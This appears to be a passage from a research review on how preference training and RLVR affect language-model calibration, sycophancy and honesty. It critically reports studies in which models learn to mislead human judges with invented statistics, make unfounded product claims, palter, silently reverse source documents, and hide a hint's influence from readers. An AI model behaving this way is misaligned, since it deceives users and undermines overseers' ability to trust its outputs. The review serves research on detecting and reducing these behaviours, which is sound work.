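Temperature scaling works perfectly if training has stretched all the log-odds by the same factor. This would happen if the reward rose in step with the log-probability that the starting model gave each answer, so that r = c · log π_base. The formula for the trained model then becomes

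π ∝ π_base · exp(β · c · log π_base) = π_base^(1 + βc)

and a temperature of T = 1 + βc recovers the original probabilities. The value of 2.5 that worked for Anthropic's models would correspond to βc = 1.5.

Temperature scaling fails if the reward favours some answers for reasons unrelated to their probability. Suppose the starting model gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40% as the capital of Australia, but Sydney's reward is 1 point higher because raters find it more familiar. At β = 1, Sydney's probability rises to 64%. Raising the temperature can bring this down towards 50% but never below it, because temperature scaling preserves the ranking of the answers.

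Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, found signs of both cases in real models. They compared the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version at each layer. When both versions gave the same answer, their predictions stayed close throughout, although the chat version ended up more confident. When they gave different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. Matching the chat model's confidence to the base model's works in the first case, but in the second it often makes the chat model underconfident because the two models give different answers.

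A single temperature can still produce a low average error. When the researchers fitted one using labelled answers, ECE fell from 10.8 points to 1.5 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 16.7 to 2.3 for the chat version of Qwen2.5 14B. The correction may not suit each question, however, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others in the same bin.

The correction may also fail on new material. Xiao and colleagues fitted temperatures for four chat models on 3,000 questions from three datasets. On other questions from those datasets, the models' calibration errors fell from 14–20 points to 6–11. On a separate set of science questions, Vicuna 7B's error fell from 8.5 to 2.2, but Olmo 2 7B's fell only from 13.3 to 11.6. The initial errors are not typical of all chat models, because the team chose these four partly for their poor calibration and left out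 Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B chat model, which showed "decent calibration performance" in the team's tests.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, addressed this unevenness by training a small add-on to predict a separate temperature for each token, which improved on earlier methods. But no rescaling can separate answers that share exactly the same confidence. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Rescaling can lower these scores to match the average accuracy of the answers, but it cannot identify which answers are wrong.

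Temperature also doesn't change how a model expresses confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models still used confident phrases more often than hedged ones even at the highest temperature settings.

### Overconfidence without human preferences

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check determines the reward, so any preference raters have for confident answers can't directly influence it. But a right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A correct answer scores 1 whether the model is 51% or 99% sure, and a wrong one scores 0 either way. "I don't know" also scores 0, so guessing instead can raise the reward but never lower it.

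Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, so that no earlier post-training could interfere. They trained one copy on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make many questions uncertain. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. They then asked each copy to state its confidence, both on the kind of task it had trained on and on other datasets.

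| Training task | Test | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 53 → 37 points |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 40 → 46 points |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | 56.1% → 72.9% | 39 → 26 points |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 45 → 49 points |

Calibration error fell on familiar tasks only because accuracy rose. After training on HotpotQA, the model got 63% of answers right and had an ECE of 37 points. These add up to 100, which implies that its stated confidence was close to 100% on almost every answer. Before training, the sum was about 93, so confidence rose too. On unfamiliar datasets, where accuracy barely improved, the extra confidence made calibration worse.

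The reward does not fully explain this rise. It directly favours concentrating probability on one answer, but it does not depend on the confidence the model states, and Damani and colleagues did not ask the model to state any during this training. The rise must be a side effect of something else the model learned, perhaps committing firmly to a guess. Rewards that do depend on confidence can correct it, and *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out which of them encourage both accuracy and calibration.

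In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an already post-trained model, Qwen3 8B, further on mathematics and tracked its token probabilities. On problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Across five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 31.1 points to 24.8.

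The researchers argue that ECE hides the damage, and they also report a measure restricted to bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 31.2 points to 36.2. But by the paper's formula, it adds up only some of the gaps that make up ECE, so it cannot be larger than ECE. Their results break this limit, so they must have calculated at least one of the two measures differently, which makes the rise hard to interpret. For stated confidence, the restricted measure fell from 42.6 to 36.3. The study is good evidence that RLVR makes a model more confident, but weaker evidence that it worsens calibration on the kind of problem the model was trained on.

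Both studies suggest that the trained models' probabilities contained information that their stated confidence left out. On HotpotQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 after RLVR, so it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, while the probability of the answer's tokens scored 0.72. The difference was much smaller in the same study's mathematics tests (0.47 against 0.52). Ma and colleagues found averages of 0.53 for stated confidence and 0.75 for token probabilities. In the models that Tian and colleagues tested, asking for a confidence score improved calibration over the token probabilities, but in these models it did not. The last step in the common account is that a model's words fail to reflect its internal evidence. Both studies measured such a failure, but training on human preferences did not cause it in these models.

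The training algorithm can produce overconfidence even when the reward favours good calibration. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3 4B to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result, so accurate probabilities received the highest reward on average. The ECE was 29 points with GRPO, but 4 points or less with two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, at almost the same accuracy.

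The researchers traced the difference to a step in GRPO that divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. Suppose an outcome happens 70% of the time and a group contains two predictions, 70% and 90%. The 90% prediction scores 0.25 higher when the outcome happens and 1.10 lower when it doesn't. On average the 70% prediction scores higher, because 0.7 × 0.25 is less than 0.3 × 1.10. In a group of two, dividing by the spread makes the gap between the scores the same size every time, so the 90% prediction gets the higher average by scoring higher 70% of the time. When the researchers removed the division, the error fell to 3.6 points. Their explanation applies to chance events and may not account for overconfidence in mathematics.

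### Training a model to be sycophantic

None of these experiments tests whether sycophancy itself damages calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* tried to test this by training Qwen3 8B with GRPO to accept planted wrong answers. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting, and earned 0.2 for hedging, with up to 0.5 extra for confident language. As a control, a second copy learned to imitate correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions. All versions then answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions, with confidence measured by the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters.

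| Version | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 9.7 points | 7.5–12.6 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 9.9 points | 8.1–13.0 | 53.9% |
| Trained to be sycophantic | 10.3 points | 8.2–13.5 | 54.9% |

The sycophantic version's error was 0.6 points higher than the original's. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 38% of the time (p = 0.38). The comparison with the control was also inconclusive (p = 0.41). Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title, but the intervals are about five points wide, so the test could have missed a small loss.

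The paper also argues that sycophancy harms calibration in a way that rescaling cannot fix. After a more flexible correction than temperature scaling, fitted on 200 of the questions, the sycophantic version had an ECE of 4.2 points and the control had 3.7. But the original model had an ECE of 6.0 after the same correction, so the remaining error is hard to attribute to sycophancy.

The training may have been too weak to show an effect. Before it began, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and the paper suggests that earlier instruction tuning made it resistant. If so, the starting model was not a base model and may already have lost some calibration. The MMLU questions also contained no user opinions, so they could show general damage to calibration, but not whether a user who insists that Australia's capital is Sydney lowers the probability the model gives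 to Canberra.

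## Confident wording and persuasive wrong answers

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people through its wording. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is 70% confident on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 of them right, so its calibration error is zero. But if it words every answer as "The answer is X", a user who accepts them all will be wrong 30% of the time.

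DeVilling argues that RLHF is to blame because raters reward fluent, confident answers and penalise admissions of doubt. The essay reports no experiments of its own. Its argument needs evidence that raters do this, and that training on their judgements makes models more convincing without making them more accurate.

### What raters miss in a confident answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers score chatbot answers for overall quality while another group marked specific errors, such as false statements, repetition and refusals. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

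In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. They then checked a sample of the answers themselves and compared their error counts with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less, but the crowdworkers marked more errors in them.

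Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). The correlation alone is weak evidence, because good answers may simply sound more assured. The tone experiment is better evidence, although the researchers who designed the study also counted the errors.

Raters seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined four public preference datasets. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 2.72% of preferred answers and 2.95% of rejected ones, so they did not help an answer win. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. These differences are small, and the analysis did not control for accuracy, so hedged answers may have lost partly because they were worse.

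A bias against hedging is enough to make a model sound confident, because readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In the same study, 25 people saw the opening words of answers to obscure questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on each answer. They relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with emphatic openings, and on answers with hedged openings about 10% of the time.

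The researchers gave similar fragments to a public reward model trained on the preference datasets. The fragments named no capital, so none of them could be right or wrong. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, a far stronger preference than the datasets contain. Unfinished answers are unusual input for a reward model, so the size of the gap may be misleading.

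*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that reward models used for PPO training gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. Correcting the reward lowered the trained models' calibration error, which suggests that this bias contributes to overconfidence.

There is less evidence about which training stage changes a model's wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared the wording of three versions of GPT-3 when they were prompted to express certainty or doubt. The base and SFT versions hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the opposite. This suggests that RLHF caused the change, but the comparison covers only one family of models, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. Hosking and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when their answers were equally good.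 They call this preliminary evidence about RLHF, but it is weak because the models differ in many ways and both learned from human preferences in some form.

Factual errors lowered the quality scores that Hosking and colleagues collected, and Sharma and colleagues found that raters favoured truthful answers. DeVilling therefore goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on the reward. But raters can penalise only the errors they notice.

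### Training a model to persuade

If raters miss certain kinds of errors, training could push a model towards making them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests.

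The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they automatically rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had judged programs by writing a few simple tests.

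People then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted as right |
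|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so an easier or harder mix of questions cannot explain the rise. Nor did the judges put in less effort, since readers used their full three minutes for both versions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

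The untrained model often argued badly for its wrong answers, for instance starting with one option and ending with the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so judges had to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

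As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for correctness. Accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose much less, so reinforcement learning does not have this effect with every reward. The programming result is weak evidence about preference training in particular, because its reward was an incomplete automatic check. RLVR could have the same weakness whenever its tests are too easy.

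### Problems with the reading experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports two serious problems in that paper's code. The training program cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. In their check, GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model also received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.

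A model in this position can do little except guess and argue well for its guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the Chatbot Arena reward, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In the original study, the model's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, where chance level with two options is 50%.

The critics then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. The critics attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but the change of model or prompt must also matter. When they cut the text again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen.

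Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limits were deliberate, because people short of time cannot check a long document either. That fairly describes many real raters, but the paper presents the set-up as standard RLHF and does not mention that the reward model never saw the passage. A developer who noticed that a model could not see the text it had to answer questions about would normally fix the problem.

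The critics did not repeat the study with human judges, and they reran only one of the three settings. A model that is right 72% of the time might still be more persuasive than before in the other 28% of cases, which the last column of the table measures. The programming experiment has milder faults. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The study still supports a narrower result, that a model learns to persuade when its reward depends on persuasion and it has no means of being right. How often ordinary preference training creates those conditions is still unknown.

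### Lost knowledge or indifference to truth

The reading experiment also cannot show that a model argued against its own beliefs, because the model usually lacked the information to form a belief. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that had the relevant facts. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning statements made without regard to whether they are true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

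The researchers distinguish four forms:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language that adds nothing of substance.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- Paltering misleads with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks.
- Unverified claims are assertions made without evidence.

Their main experiment simulated a marketplace, with Llama 3 8B as the shopper's assistant. The assistant had information about three products, while the shopper could see only the prices and asked about a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the feature out. They then recorded how often the assistant told the shopper that the product had it.

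| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not listed | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF raised the odds of a positive claim more when the claim was unfounded than when it was true. It multiplied the odds by about 6 when the claim was true, 16 when it was false and 21 when the assistant had no information.

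To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues asked it about the same features in multiple-choice form and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then measured how closely its claims followed its beliefs:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true, from 0 to 1, and its claim, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also asserts the third, the index rises to 0.35. A model that consistently lied would also score low, because its claims would be the opposite of its beliefs.

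After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model was less confused about the truth than "uncommitted to reporting it". This is good evidence for the last step in the common account, in which a model ends up saying things its own evidence does not support. "Indifference" somewhat overstates the change, because the facts still influenced the trained model's answers. It claimed the feature more often when the feature was present than when it was absent.

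The four forms of bullshit also became more common in the marketplace, with increases ranging from 27 points for weasel words to 58 for paltering. The estimated harm from paltering, measured on the study's scale for how good a shopper's purchase was, rose from 0.49 to 0.89. A test that only checks whether each statement is true would miss paltering. The labels for these forms are less reliable than the figures on product features, because a language model assigned them, and people who labelled the same kind of material agreed with one another little more than chance would predict.

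This study isolates the effect of preference training better than most, because the researchers compared the same model before and after RLHF. But they rewarded the model for the user's immediate satisfaction, in a setting where the user could not check its claims. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, the same training raised the four forms by only 8 to 10 points. The marketplace result therefore shows what rewarding satisfaction can do, but it probably exaggerates the effect of typical preference data, in which some raters do check the facts.

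### Silent changes to a source text

A model can also mislead by changing what it was asked to report. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in each pair differed only in the claim, which models would normally accept in one and reject in the other. The researchers asked models to summarise the documents and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if the model added a separate note saying the claim was wrong.

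Every model tested was less faithful to documents it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some models softened the document's claim, and some reversed it without noting the change. The resulting summary may be factually correct, but it misrepresents the document. This is nearly the opposite of sycophancy, because the model puts its own view ahead of the text the user supplied.

The gap counts open refusals as well as concealment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but it refused 46.6% of the disputed documents on safety-related topics and silently reversed only 1.3%. After preference training, Tülu 3 70B silently reversed 46.9% of these documents. Users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but they have no reason to doubt a fluent summary that reverses what the document says.

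Published checkpoints show when the gap grew:

| Model | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

The RLVR stage after DPO did not close the gap in either family. DPO also made the failures harder to see. In Tülu 3 70B, silent reversals on safety-related topics rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

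Zahraei and colleagues then trained their own models on the Tülu 3 data. SFT produced a gap of 9.7 points and DPO added 12.1, so preference training accounted for a little over half of the total. When they rebuilt the preference pairs to favour faithful summaries of disputed documents and reran only the DPO stage, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is strong evidence that the preference data affect the behaviour. They caution that they cannot separate the effect of DPO from that of its training data, because another algorithm might produce the same result from those pairs. The distinction matters for choosing an algorithm, but preference training would be responsible in either case.

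It is less clear how training on the original pairs produced the habit. The researchers suggest that the pairs marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. Yet removing the safety data reduced the overall gap after DPO only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. The Tülu 3 reward model also scored the faithful summary higher in 78.6% of safety-related comparisons, although a second way of pairing the summaries gave a conflicting result. Blank and colleagues similarly found that sycophancy increased after training on pairs that did not appear to reward it.

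Silent reversal may be rare outside documents written for the test. In an experiment with 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37–46% of the time when asked directly, mostly because they hedged. Only 2 of the 4,592 responses across all prompts reversed the claim.

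## Removing the reward for agreement

If training pays a model more for endorsing a false claim than for correcting it, the simplest repair is to take the extra pay away. Shapira and colleagues worked out how much to take. When the user's claim is false, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses it, and they leave all other rewards alone:

λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m1/m0)}

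In the odds formula, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m1/m0. Subtracting λ from the reward for agreement multiplies m1 by e^(−βλ), and this value of λ is just large enough to bring the ratio back to 1.

In the Sydney example, every agreeing answer scored 1 point more than every correction, so m1/m0 was e^β. The formula then gives λ = (1/β) · β = 1 at any optimisation pressure. Subtracting 1 point from each agreeing answer makes both kinds of answer score the same, so the odds of agreement stay at 0.43 and the model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training. Without the subtraction, it would agree 54% of the time at β = 1.

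When rewards are less tidy, λ depends on β. In the earlier case where one correction in twenty was exceptionally good, λ is 0.59 at β = 0.2 but zero at β = 1, where the excellent corrections already reduce agreement. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward agreement.

Every endorsing answer loses the same amount of reward, so training still favours clear endorsements over muddled ones, and likewise for corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest (in KL divergence) to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced.

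The penalty keeps preference training from increasing sycophancy, but it does not remove what the model already had. A model that endorsed the false claim 80% of the time before preference training will still do so 80% of the time afterwards. This is a serious limit, since Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy they measured was already present after SFT. A developer could choose a larger penalty, though the formula does not determine how large it should be. With λ = 2 in the Sydney example, corrections would score 1 point higher than agreement, and at β = 1 agreement would fall from 30% to 14%, or from 80% to 60%.

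Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one penalty for all false claims, which holds agreement steady only on average. Suppose agreement starts at 30% on two prompts, and agreeing answers score 2 points higher than other answers on the first prompt but the same on the second. At β = 1, a shared penalty of about 1.2 keeps average agreement at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the first prompt and falls to 11% on the second.

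They did not train a model with either version. They think sycophancy is fairly easy to lower with a reliable detector of agreement, but that it is harder to tell whether the other benefits of preference training would survive.

### A penalty read from the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman tried a practical version of the idea before the theory appeared, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). The reward model is itself a language model, so they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, to separate sycophantic answers from others, using about 400 labelled examples. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

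In the test, the chat model OpenChat-3.5 commented on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. The researchers measured how much more often the comment became warmer when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. This gap is zero for a model that ignores the user's taste. They then used best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of N drafts, with N up to 32. When UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on human preferences, picked the drafts, the gap widened as N grew without the penalty but narrowed with it. When Starling-RM, trained only on machine-made preferences, picked them, the gap narrowed even without the penalty, and narrowed faster with it.

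Shapira and colleagues cite this as empirical support for a single shared penalty, but the support is partial. Praising a poem is not making a false claim, and some of the probe's training examples were comments on other poems. Best-of-N also only chooses among answers from an unchanged model, so the model could not learn to evade the probe.

### Penalties during reinforcement learning

OpenAI has used a similar penalty on a commercial scale. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, after the GPT-4o episode, the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real traffic, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common among free users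 and 75% among paying users.

Those reductions are large, and the live figures make it unlikely that the model had merely learned the test set. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in much more than this reward, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) wrote two opposing pieces of evidence for each question and recorded how a model answered with each one. They then added a user who claimed authority and asserted an opinion. Their reward, used with the GRPO algorithm, had five parts. Four rewarded the model for staying close to the answer it gave without the user's pressure, for following the evidence, for taking the position the evidence supported and, on factual questions, for being correct. The fifth penalised hedging and agreement with the asserted opinion.

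On Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, in which the user suggests a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate of five models fell from 69–80% to 53–64%. The training contained no prompts of that form, so the improvement generalized, although the models were still sycophantic more than half the time. On ELEPHANT, they validated users less and avoided clear guidance less often, but were no better at questioning a flawed premise or a user's moral judgement.

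When the team removed the agreement penalty, the score for hedging and echoing the user rose from 0 to 0.29, while answers drifted under pressure about as little as before. Removing the reward for staying close to the unpressured answer instead raised the drift score from 0.03 to 0.15. By these measures, an agreement penalty alone would not have made the models resist pressure. The outside benchmarks deserve more weight than these scores, because the same small language model supplied both the scores and the rewards, and the paper reports a negative value for an average of probabilities, which cannot be negative.

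Without safeguards, the model in the experiment also drifted towards short, noncommittal replies, averaging under 60 tokens by step 400. These replies could satisfy a detector because they endorsed nothing, but they were unhelpful. The team prevented this collapse with a round of SFT beforehand and a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. Subtler evasions may be harder to spot, because people often convey agreement through framing or omission. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will make systematic errors of this sort and that optimisation may exploit them.

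### Changing the training examples

Developers can also try to stop the preference data from rewarding agreement. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts is right, developers should have each answer rated by people who did not write the prompt, but nobody has yet tested this.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose using more representative raters and balancing valid and invalid claims. If users are right in 90 of 100 training pairs and raters always choose the accurate answer, a reward model that always favours agreement predicts 90 choices correctly. If users are right in only 50, it predicts only half correctly and has to learn something else to do better.

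Balancing works only if raters prefer the response that corrects the user when the user is wrong. Chatbot Arena's voters leaned towards agreement on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, so giving those pairs more weight without relabelling them would make the reward worse. The proposal is also untested, and it may not help with Olmo 3, whose preference pairs transmitted sycophancy even though they hardly ever showed a user making a false correction.

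*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* uses synthetic training examples made from public language tasks with known answers. A user might introduce herself as a professor of linguistics and insist that "this movie rocks!" is a negative review. The correct answer in training is that the review is positive. In other examples the user is right, so the model can do well only by ignoring the user's opinion.

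The results transfer poorly. Papadatos and Freedman report that the original intervention cut sycophancy by an average of 20% on questions about language research, which resemble the training tasks, but did not improve answers on politics or philosophy. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters on such data. When a question included a user's error, accuracy rose from 7–12% to 20–24%, far below the 48–57% they scored without the error. When the user challenged its answer afterwards, Llama 2 got only 8% right with this training, compared with 12% without it.

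### Which claims are false?

These penalties and relabelled examples all depend on someone knowing when the user is wrong. Papadatos and Freedman first trained their probe only on matters of opinion, with every agreement labelled sycophantic. The probe learned to penalise all agreement, even with a user who says that the earth is round, so they had to add examples in which the user was right.

A detector that gets the facts wrong can train a model to agree less often with true claims. Suppose a model agrees 70% of the time with a user who says that Canberra is Australia's capital, and the reward is otherwise neutral. If the detector wrongly marks the claim as false, a penalty of 1 for agreeing cuts agreement to 46% at β = 1 and to below 2% at β = 5. Language models are usable detectors when the facts are well known, but they are least reliable on obscure or disputed claims, where raters most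 need help.

Some newer methods avoid the problem by comparing the model with itself. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded how Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered plain questions, then trained each model to give the same answers when a user suggested a wrong one. After training, the models agreed with wrong suggestions less often, and their accuracy on plain questions did not fall.

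Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, turned the same comparison into a reward. Suppose a model picks a certain wrong answer 5% of the time on a plain question and 40% of the time when the prompt hints at it. Each answer to the hinted question then earns

reward = −(0.40 − 0.05) · (T − 0.40)

where T is 1 if the answer follows the hint and 0 if not. Following the hint earns −0.21 and ignoring it earns +0.14, and both rewards shrink to zero as the two rates converge. Because the target is the model's behaviour without the hint, and not its behaviour before training, this reward can remove sycophancy that the starting model already had. In two open models it reduced the influence of several kinds of hint that the training had not included.

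The same study found that a model trained to copy its plain answers in full may learn to stop mentioning the hint while still following it. This hides the hint's influence from anyone reading the answer. Rewarding only the final choice largely avoided this problem.

A third approach uses a scoring rule taken from surveys. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) had a model answer each true-or-false question many times and predict how often its other attempts would give each answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the model predicted. If the model answers "true" in 60% of attempts but predicted 45% every time, "true" scores log(0.60/0.45), or 0.29, and "false" scores log(0.40/0.55), or −0.32. A second term rewards accurate predictions. On the team's own benchmark, the share of answers that flipped under pressure fell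 from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Fine-tuning on labelled synthetic data did about as well with much less computing, so the method is mainly useful for questions whose answers nobody has labelled.

None of these methods corrects the model's own mistakes. If a model has wrongly learned that Australia's capital is Sydney, these methods will train it to keep giving that answer, even to a user who correctly says Canberra.

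### Measuring needless disagreement

A test that counts only agreement with false claims would give a perfect score to a model that contradicted everyone. Beigi and colleagues therefore also collected 1,000 questions that each model had got wrong and had the user suggest the right answer, adding "I am not sure". The table shows the share of these corrections that the models accepted, along with their accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer. The ranges cover three models.

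| Method | Right suggestions accepted | Accuracy despite a user's error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | 61–75% | 4–9% |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic examples | 27–47% | 20–24% |
| GRPO, rewarding correct final answers | 36–50% | 28–37% |
| SMART, the team's own method | 65–80% | 43–50% |

Training on synthetic examples made models reject many valid corrections, while step-by-step prompting left them accepting nearly any correction, valid or not. SMART, which also rewards reasoning steps that make the correct answer more certain, did best on both counts, so a model can resist errors without rejecting good advice. One of SMART's accuracy figures does not match the gain reported beside it, and the low end of its range may be 38%. The test did not include the untrained models without special prompting, so the size of the overcorrection is uncertain.

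It is also debatable whether a model should accept a suggestion from a user who gives no reason and admits being unsure. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether it turns out to be right. They compared how often models adopted answers suggested by the user and by a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. Half the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the credible source 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98% of the time. Opus looks far less sycophantic when only the user's suggestions are counted, but it was also far less likely to follow the credible source.

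Differences between models could reflect how readily each one changes its answers, so the researchers also tested remedies on individual models. They added prompts warning against deference to the user and, in open models, adjusted the activations directly. The more a remedy reduced deference to the user, the more it reduced deference to reliable sources (correlations of 0.87 and 0.90). Setting 1,000 weights linked to sycophancy to zero also made two open models less likely to accept sound corrections, although their general abilities barely changed.

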